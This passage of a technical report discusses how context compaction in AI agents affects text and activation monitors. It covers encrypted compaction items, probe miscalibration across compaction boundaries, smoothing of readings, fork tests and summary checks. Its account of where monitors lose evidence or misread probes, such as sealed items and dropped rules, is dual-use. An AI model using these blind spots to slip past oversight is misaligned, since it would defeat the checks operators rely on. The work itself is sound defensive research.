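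A system can also keep keys and values that a language model computed from ordinary text, as Penaloza and colleagues' method does for the tokens it retains. These vectors can contain conclusions that the model never wrote down, so two agents with identical summaries could be in different states if only one kept the old vectors.

*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly hidden vectors can affect a conversation, though its method is for steering a model, not compaction. The method runs a short instruction through the model, stores the resulting keys and values for a few layers, and lets later tokens attend to them. In tests on conversations where the requested style changed partway through, Qwen3-30B-A3B followed the new style more closely with this method than with a written instruction (0.816 against 0.438 on the paper's scale), although a judge rated its responses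 somewhat lower in quality. The instruction never appears in the transcript, so someone reading only the transcript would see the style change but not the reason for it.

### What OpenAI discloses about its sealed items

In its current guide, OpenAI calls the encrypted item from its compaction service "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Apart from the general description quoted earlier, the guide specifies only that automatic compaction stores the definitions of any tools the developer added during the conversation. These definitions survive repeated compactions. When the developer requests a compaction explicitly, the item does not include them, so an agent could lose access to those tools.

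Part of the new context can remain readable. A sample response in OpenAI's reference pages has the user's message in plain text, followed by the sealed item. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a user quotes a passage from the documentation. According to that passage, the service keeps all earlier user messages word for word and replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning with one item that preserves "the model's latent understanding". The current guide mentions only that the new context can include some items from the old one.

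"Latent understanding" could mean vectors, or it could loosely describe a written summary. Several details fit a written summary better. The guide refers to the model producing a "summary", and the service has accepted custom instructions for compaction, though OpenAI now lists them as deprecated. The documentation of ExOpenAI, a third-party library for the service, describes the field as the encrypted content of a "compaction summary" and gives a maximum of 10,485,760 characters.

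If the characters encode binary data in the usual way, with four characters for every three bytes, that limit allows an item to hold at most 7.5 MiB. In the hypothetical model used earlier, where each token's keys and values take 128 KiB, this is enough for 60 tokens, so an item could not hold the full cache of a long session. It could hold a very long text, or several hundred vectors for the model's input. Encryption usually hides the content of data but not its length, so the length of real items might rule out more possibilities. For example, an item of a few kilobytes would be too small for the keys and values of even one token in that model.

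OpenAI doesn't specify in the guide whether the item holds text or vectors, what the service leaves out, or how it treats rules and unresolved doubts. A developer who has kept the original messages can compare the agent's later behaviour with them, but can't check the item for a false permission or a missing prohibition. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, Codex has since early June also encrypted the instructions that a main agent gives to its subagents, and the session history contains an unreadable string in their place.

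### Comparing what each carrier reveals

| Carrier | What can cross | Who can inspect it | Whether a probe trained on ordinary text still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary from a prompt | What the text states or implies | Anyone with the record | It should, since the model is reading ordinary text |
| Summary from a trained model | The same, perhaps with cues in the wording | Anyone with the record, who might miss such cues | Needs rechecking, because training changed the weights |
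| Old keys and values | Also conclusions that the model never wrote down | Whoever runs the model, with a suitable readout | On new tokens perhaps, but not directly on the stored vectors |
| Learned summary vectors | Whatever training made useful, up to a fixed size | Whoever runs the model, with a suitable readout | The same, and a readout may fail if the vectors drift |
| Sealed item | Undisclosed, apart from tool definitions | Presumably only the provider | The developer has no activations to read; the provider might |

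The last column is mostly inference from how the methods work. A typical probe reads the residual stream at some token. Keys and values are projections of the residual stream into shorter vectors, so that probe doesn't fit them and a researcher would have to train another. The original probe can still read tokens after the boundary, which attend to the stored vectors. But it was trained on contexts in which everything the model attended to came from visible text, so its scores could be systematically too high or too low.

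The most reliable version of Haq's method would create a further difficulty, because it uses the carried state to adjust the model's weights for the next prediction. The same sentence can then produce different activations depending on the state, even if the rest of the context is identical. A researcher could measure the effect on a probe by carrying one history across a boundary twice, once as text and once as vectors, and comparing the probe's readings for a known fact, such as whether the last test had passed.

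## How a monitor should measure and treat the boundary

A monitor is a program that checks an agent's work for things its operator wants to catch, such as forbidden actions or signs of deception, and raises an alarm or stops the agent if it finds any. A text monitor reads the record of the agent's work, usually with a second language model. An activation monitor runs probes on the internal state of the agent's model. Compaction changes the input to both, so an operator who ignores the boundary could misread an effect of the shorter history as a sign that the agent has become safer.

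### What each kind of monitor loses

A text monitor needs both the full transcript and the compacted context. If it reads only the agent's context, it loses whatever the summary omits at the same moment the agent does. The full transcript keeps that information but doesn't show what the agent still has. In the earlier example, an agent read a log in which a deployment script deleted data. If the agent runs the script again after a compaction, the operator will want to know whether the agent's context still contained the warning.

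An activation monitor loses the old activations, but an operator with the weights and the exact tokens can recreate them. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a monitor has only activations from a similar text. Four models judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, after a user hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the conversation ended, so it could read the cached vectors but not change them.

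| Text behind the monitor's activations | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words, packed into one user message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words, after a new system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Light paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The figures are AUROCs. Changing the format lowered them by 0.01 to 0.02, and changing the words by 0.07 to 0.10. Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt even the first row's caches, by running the exact tokens through the model again, and monitors performed almost identically on these and on live caches. Losing the cache therefore barely affects a monitor's performance if the operator has kept the exact record, but a reworded record is a noticeably worse substitute. A summary would probably be worse still, because it is also much shorter.

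Each row had its own monitor, trained on that kind of text. A monitor trained on ordinary conversations and then applied to summaries could do worse than any of these monitors.

### Three reasons for a lower probe score

Suppose a probe estimates whether the agent represents the deployment script as dangerous. It gives 0.8 before a compaction and 0.2 after it.

The model's state may have changed because the new context describes the situation differently. For example, the summary might report that the agent has repaired the script. The probe's reading of the model's state would then be accurate, even if the report is false.

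The summary may also omit the evidence. Without the log, nothing in its context would lead the model to represent any danger. The probe's reading of the model is again accurate, but the script is as dangerous as before.

The third possibility is that the model still represents the danger and the probe is miscalibrated. If a probe is calibrated, the condition is present in, for example, about 80 percent of the cases it scores at 0.8. Developers can establish calibration only for the kinds of text they test, and compaction changes the text's length and format.

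Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that length alone can make a probe nearly useless. They trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and fixed each probe's alarm threshold. They then tested the probes on short prompts and on prompts padded with code to nearly a million tokens.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
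|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Highest scores only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens fails on long prompts because a few relevant tokens hardly affect the average. Suppose 200 tokens score 0.9 and all others score 0.1. The average is 0.102 in a context of 100,000 tokens. If a compaction keeps those 200 tokens in a context of 3,000, the average rises to 0.153, though the evidence is the same. If a probe takes the highest score instead, its reading tends to fall at a compaction even when no relevant text is removed, because a shorter context has fewer tokens that could score high by chance.

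Kramár and colleagues did not test compaction. In most sessions, compaction replaces long text with shorter text, which is closer to what these probes were trained on, so as far as length is concerned, the reading after compaction may be better calibrated than the one before. The change in format is a separate problem. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes software for running probes on live models, lists new prompt templates among the changes that can degrade a probe, and a summary with fixed headings and an introductory notice is such a change.

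A live probe can also receive a different set of tokens at the boundary. On an ordinary step it receives only the newest tokens, because the older ones are already in the cache, but on the first call after a compaction it receives the summary and everything that follows. Reading one fixed position, such as the last token of the prompt, avoids this difference.

To find out which explanation applies, an operator can put the missing log back into the compacted context and run the probe again. A higher score suggests that the compacted context lacked evidence. To check calibration, the operator needs a set of sessions where the answer is known. They would state the danger explicitly in both the full histories and the summaries, confirm from the model's answers that it has registered the danger, and compare the probe's scores. If the summaries score lower, the probe needs a different threshold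 after compaction. Nobody appears to have published such a calibration for compacted contexts.

### Why one running average is not enough

Single readings are noisy, so a monitor may smooth them with a running average such as

s_t = 0.95 s_(t−1) + 0.05 p_t,

where p_t is the probe's reading at step t. If the reading has been steady at 0.8 and falls to 0.2 at a compaction, the average n steps later is

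s = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95ⁿ.

This value is 0.508 after 13 steps and 0.493 after 14, so an alarm set at 0.5 would stay on for 13 steps after the reading had fallen.

Resetting the average at the boundary removes the delay but also erases the history. If the monitor restarts from the first new reading, it shows 0.2 at once and no longer reflects the earlier 0.8. Restarting from zero is worse, because even if the reading stayed at 0.8, the average would take 20 steps to climb back above 0.5.

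A different smoothing rate wouldn't solve this. Let s_b be the average at the boundary and m the weighted average of the readings since then. After n further steps,

s = 0.95ⁿ s_b + (1 − 0.95ⁿ) m.

The monitor reports only s. A value of 0.5 could mean that the reading has always been 0.5, or that it fell from 0.8 to 0.2 about 14 steps ago. The operator needs s_b and m separately, using m to help decide whether to stop the agent's next action, and s_b to help decide whether a person should review the session or whether the agent should keep its permissions.

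So the monitor should keep a current reading, smoothed only over the steps since the last boundary, and a separate session history that compaction doesn't change. The history could hold the average and highest value for each stretch between boundaries, with a pointer to the text that produced the highest value. In the example, the current reading would be 0.2 and the history would show 0.8 before the boundary. The operator might let the agent keep working but require approval before it runs the script. A reviewer also needs a way to close an entry, or one false alarm would restrict the agent for the rest of the session.

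Peiris gives a related reason for keeping a history: a model's representation of its situation develops over many turns in ways that individual emotion readings can't capture.

The highest value alone is a poor summary of a probe's history. One probe that Kramár's team tested reports the maximum of a running average over tokens. It gave false alarms on 1.0 percent of short harmless prompts and 13.6 percent of long ones, because the maximum can rise but never fall as the text gets longer.

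The harness would also have to store the history under the session's name. Undercurrent creates a new copy of each probe for every request so that one user's data can't leak into another's. An agent sends a new request at every step, so an average kept inside the probe would restart each time, even without a compaction.

### A fork test with probes

Woolford and Suzuki restarted one saved session many times to compare what agents did after different compactions. The same design could show what happens to a probe reading after compaction. This test would need four versions of the session.

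| Version | What the model reads | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | Full history, with the live cache | The baseline |
| Rebuilt cache | Identical text, with all vectors recomputed | Clearing the cache |
| Usual summary | The harness's own summary | Compaction as deployed |
| Paraphrased summary | The same facts in other words | The summary's wording |

For each version, the effect is

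E = (mean reading − mean reading without compaction) / (standard deviation of the readings without compaction).

Suppose the uncompacted runs average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the runs with a cleared cache, the summary and the paraphrase average 0.79, 0.55 and 0.70. The effects are then −0.2, −5 and −2 standard deviations. In this example, clearing the cache barely changes the reading, while the summary lowers it a great deal. More than half of that drop depends on how the summary is worded, because the paraphrase contains the same facts but lowers the reading by only 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the summary.

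At the last token of the prompt, every uncompacted run has the same text, so the readings would differ only by rounding errors, and dividing by such a small spread would make any effect look enormous. It would be better to average the reading over the agent's first response, which the model samples afresh in each run, stopping before any new tool result arrives. The experimenter should also report the raw difference, which is −0.25 here for the usual summary.

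With 17 runs per version, a standard comparison of two means would detect a difference of one standard deviation about 80 percent of the time. Detecting a difference half that size equally often would take 64 runs per version. Runs that share a summary are not independent, so the experimenter needs many summaries, not just many continuations of one.

The rebuilt cache may not give the same readings as the live one, even though cached and recomputed inference are mathematically equivalent. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) explains that the two add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured a related effect by changing only the number of requests that the server processed together. This moved activations by about 1 percent in the common bf16 number format, in no consistent direction. In fp16, the effect was roughly one-eighth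 as large.

Small differences can grow as the model generates text. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared live and rebuilt caches at the boundary between two stages of reasoning, then swapped them and found that the divergence moved with the cache. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) points out that running one request at a time doesn't remove the problem, because reusing a cached prefix changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass.

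Experimenters can avoid most of this noise by using batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order no matter how the server groups the work. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), a server using them produced identical text with and without prefix caching on all 3,380 test items. If the rebuilt version still differed under these conditions, the most likely cause would be a mistake in the saved record, such as a missing block of reasoning.

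All four versions should run on the same configuration. The heavier model compression in Woolford and Suzuki's uncompacted runs might shift a probe's readings even if it doesn't change the agent's choices. An experimenter can avoid this by picking a session well short of the window's limit and forcing an early compaction. The summaries would still be much shorter than the full history, so a low reading could come from the probe's calibration. Adding irrelevant text to some summaries would help show how much length contributes.

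Nobody appears to have run this test. The closest work is Wang and colleagues' study of deleted reasoning, which probed a separate model rather than the agent's own.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Developers without access to activations can still compare a summary with what the agent does when it has its full history. Chen and colleagues built *Slipstream* to do this. When the context reaches the threshold, a second process writes the summary while the agent keeps working from the old context. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 2.1 more steps in web research (BrowseComp) and 3.7 in coding (SWE-bench Verified). Neither process uses the other's output, so the new steps are an independent check on the summary.

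A judge model gives the summary two scores from 0 to 10. The plan score depends on whether the agent's new steps pursue what the summary lists as unfinished. The information score depends on whether the summary contains the facts those steps rely on. If the rounded average is at least 7, the harness adopts the summary and appends the new steps verbatim. Otherwise, it pauses the agent and repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis. In the earlier example where a summary dropped the candidate Tom, the agent's next step with its full history was to continue checking Tom, which would have exposed the omission.

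| Agent and task | Ordinary compaction | Slipstream |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, coding | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, web research | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, coding | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, web research | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% |

The ranges cover three compaction thresholds, and Slipstream solved more tasks at each one. It also cut total time by 11 to 40 percent because the agent no longer waited for the summary. Compacting in parallel without the judge kept most of the time savings but left accuracy close to that of ordinary compaction, so the accuracy gain came from the judge's check. Judges with 2 or 3 billion parameters still raised Qwen's coding score by 4.8 to 9.8 points.

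The judge rejected only 5.4 to 8.5 percent of coding summaries and 1.0 to 3.5 percent of web research summaries. These rejections could still explain the gains because the agents compacted often. With five compactions per task and a 7 percent rejection rate, about 30 percent of tasks would include at least one rejected summary.

The method has a serious gap as a safety check. The judge is given the summary and the new steps but not the old history, so it can't detect a missing rule that those few steps don't involve. Chen and colleagues found that 88 percent of the first visible errors in coding appeared within three steps, and all of those in web research within two. But these were errors in the task, whereas a missing rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, might not matter for hours.

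The scoring rule is also lenient. A summary that scores 10 for its plan and 4 for its information averages 7, so the harness would adopt it. Yet the judge's instructions define a 4 as missing some key information. An operator could require at least 7 on both scales.

The tests used fairly small models that compacted at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens in coding and 16,000 to 64,000 in web research. They don't show how much a frontier model would gain if it compacted near a million tokens.

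Slipstream's design could also support a small fork test at every compaction, though this use is untested. The model processes the agent's new steps once after the full history and again after the summary. An operator with access to activations could compare a probe's readings on the same words in both passes, without an additional model call. The new steps might restate something the summary lost, which would hide part of compaction's effect.

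### Practical steps and their costs

| Step | Status | Computation | Storage | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log every boundary | Some harnesses do; benefit to monitors untested | Negligible | The new context and a few details | The summary may contain user data |
| Keep the full record outside the agent | Common; rebuilding activations from it tested | None until someone replays it | Under a megabyte for 176,000 tokens | Keeps everything the compaction removed |
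| Check the summary against the next steps | Tested in Slipstream | Under 1% of total time for judging and repairs | Very little | The judge sees recent work |
| Compare the summary with its source | In use in Gemini CLI; benefit not established | A model call over the whole history | A short verdict | A separate checker sees the whole session |
| Recheck standing rules | Reinserting rules tested; a separate check proposed | Very little for exact wording | A short list | Low, unless the rules are confidential |
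| Keep a current reading and a session history | Proposed | Small for simple probes | Under a megabyte | Readings derive from user data |

A useful log entry would record the compaction method, the summariser, the length before and after, the exact new context, and any missing probe readings. Undercurrent can run probes in the background and discard readings when a probe falls behind. In one of Khatri's tests, a deliberately slow probe lost about half of its 1,008 readings. When the software made the model wait for the probe, no readings were lost, but generation slowed by 53 percent. An operator could use the slower setting only for the first response after a boundary.

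The full record is worth keeping even if the agent never uses it. Salle and colleagues found that writing the old context to a file for the agent did not consistently improve its scores, but a reviewer needs the record to see what the summary changed. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) describes a system that keeps the original history available while the agent works from a reduced version. The system leaves the exact text in the context if it can't confirm that a reduced item preserves what the task requires.

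Saving activations takes far more space than saving text. If a model's activations have 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, a single layer takes 8 KiB per token, or 1.34 GiB for a history of 176,128 tokens. One probe score per token takes 688 KiB for the same history. It makes sense to keep the exact tokens and the scores, and to recompute activations only when a reviewer needs them. A developer can't recompute activations from a sealed item.

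The harness should treat the summary as an action, because every later step depends on it. It should hold the summary back until it passes a check, as it might hold back a command that deletes files. The check should look for permissions without a source, open questions presented as settled, and instructions to hide something. A checker can catch suspicious wording from the summary alone, but it also needs the source to recognise a false permission.

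*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) surveyed coding agents and found that only Gemini CLI checks its own compaction. After writing the summary, the model takes another turn to look for lost information. The same model might overlook the same omission twice. A different model could check better, but it would have to process the history from the beginning, which would add $8 to each compaction for the 800,000-token session priced earlier.

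A monitor can save money by using the expensive check only when a cheap one is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues sent prompts to a language model only when the probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low. One such combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. This rule could fail at a boundary if the summary has removed the evidence, because the probe's score may then be so low that the harness never calls the language model. The harness should therefore also run the full comparison when the score has changed a lot since before the compaction.

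If the harness pins rules outside the summary, the monitor can check after each compaction that the new context contains the exact wording of every current rule. The monitor should also have its own copy of the rules and keep checking the agent's actions against it. Otherwise, a rule lost from the agent's context could also disappear from the monitor's checks.

How much probes slow generation depends on the hardware. On a laptop running GPT-2, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per generated token, or about 2.7 percent. Khatri has not measured the slowdown on graphics processors, where each token takes much less time and the probes' work would be a larger share of it.

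Privacy limits how much an operator should keep. The full record may contain passwords or personal details that the compaction removed from the agent's context. Probe readings are also sensitive because they derive from what the user wrote. An emotion vector can respond to the user's distress as well as the agent's situation, so a log of its readings is partly a record of the user's feelings. Undercurrent's output logs contain only the size and number format of activations, and by default it removes prompt text before sending results to another server. Khatri recommends that operators tell users what they monitor and delete the data when they no longer need it. Once an operator deletes the full record, reviewers can't use it to rebuild the old activations, so the retention period also limits how long they have to investigate a suspicious boundary.
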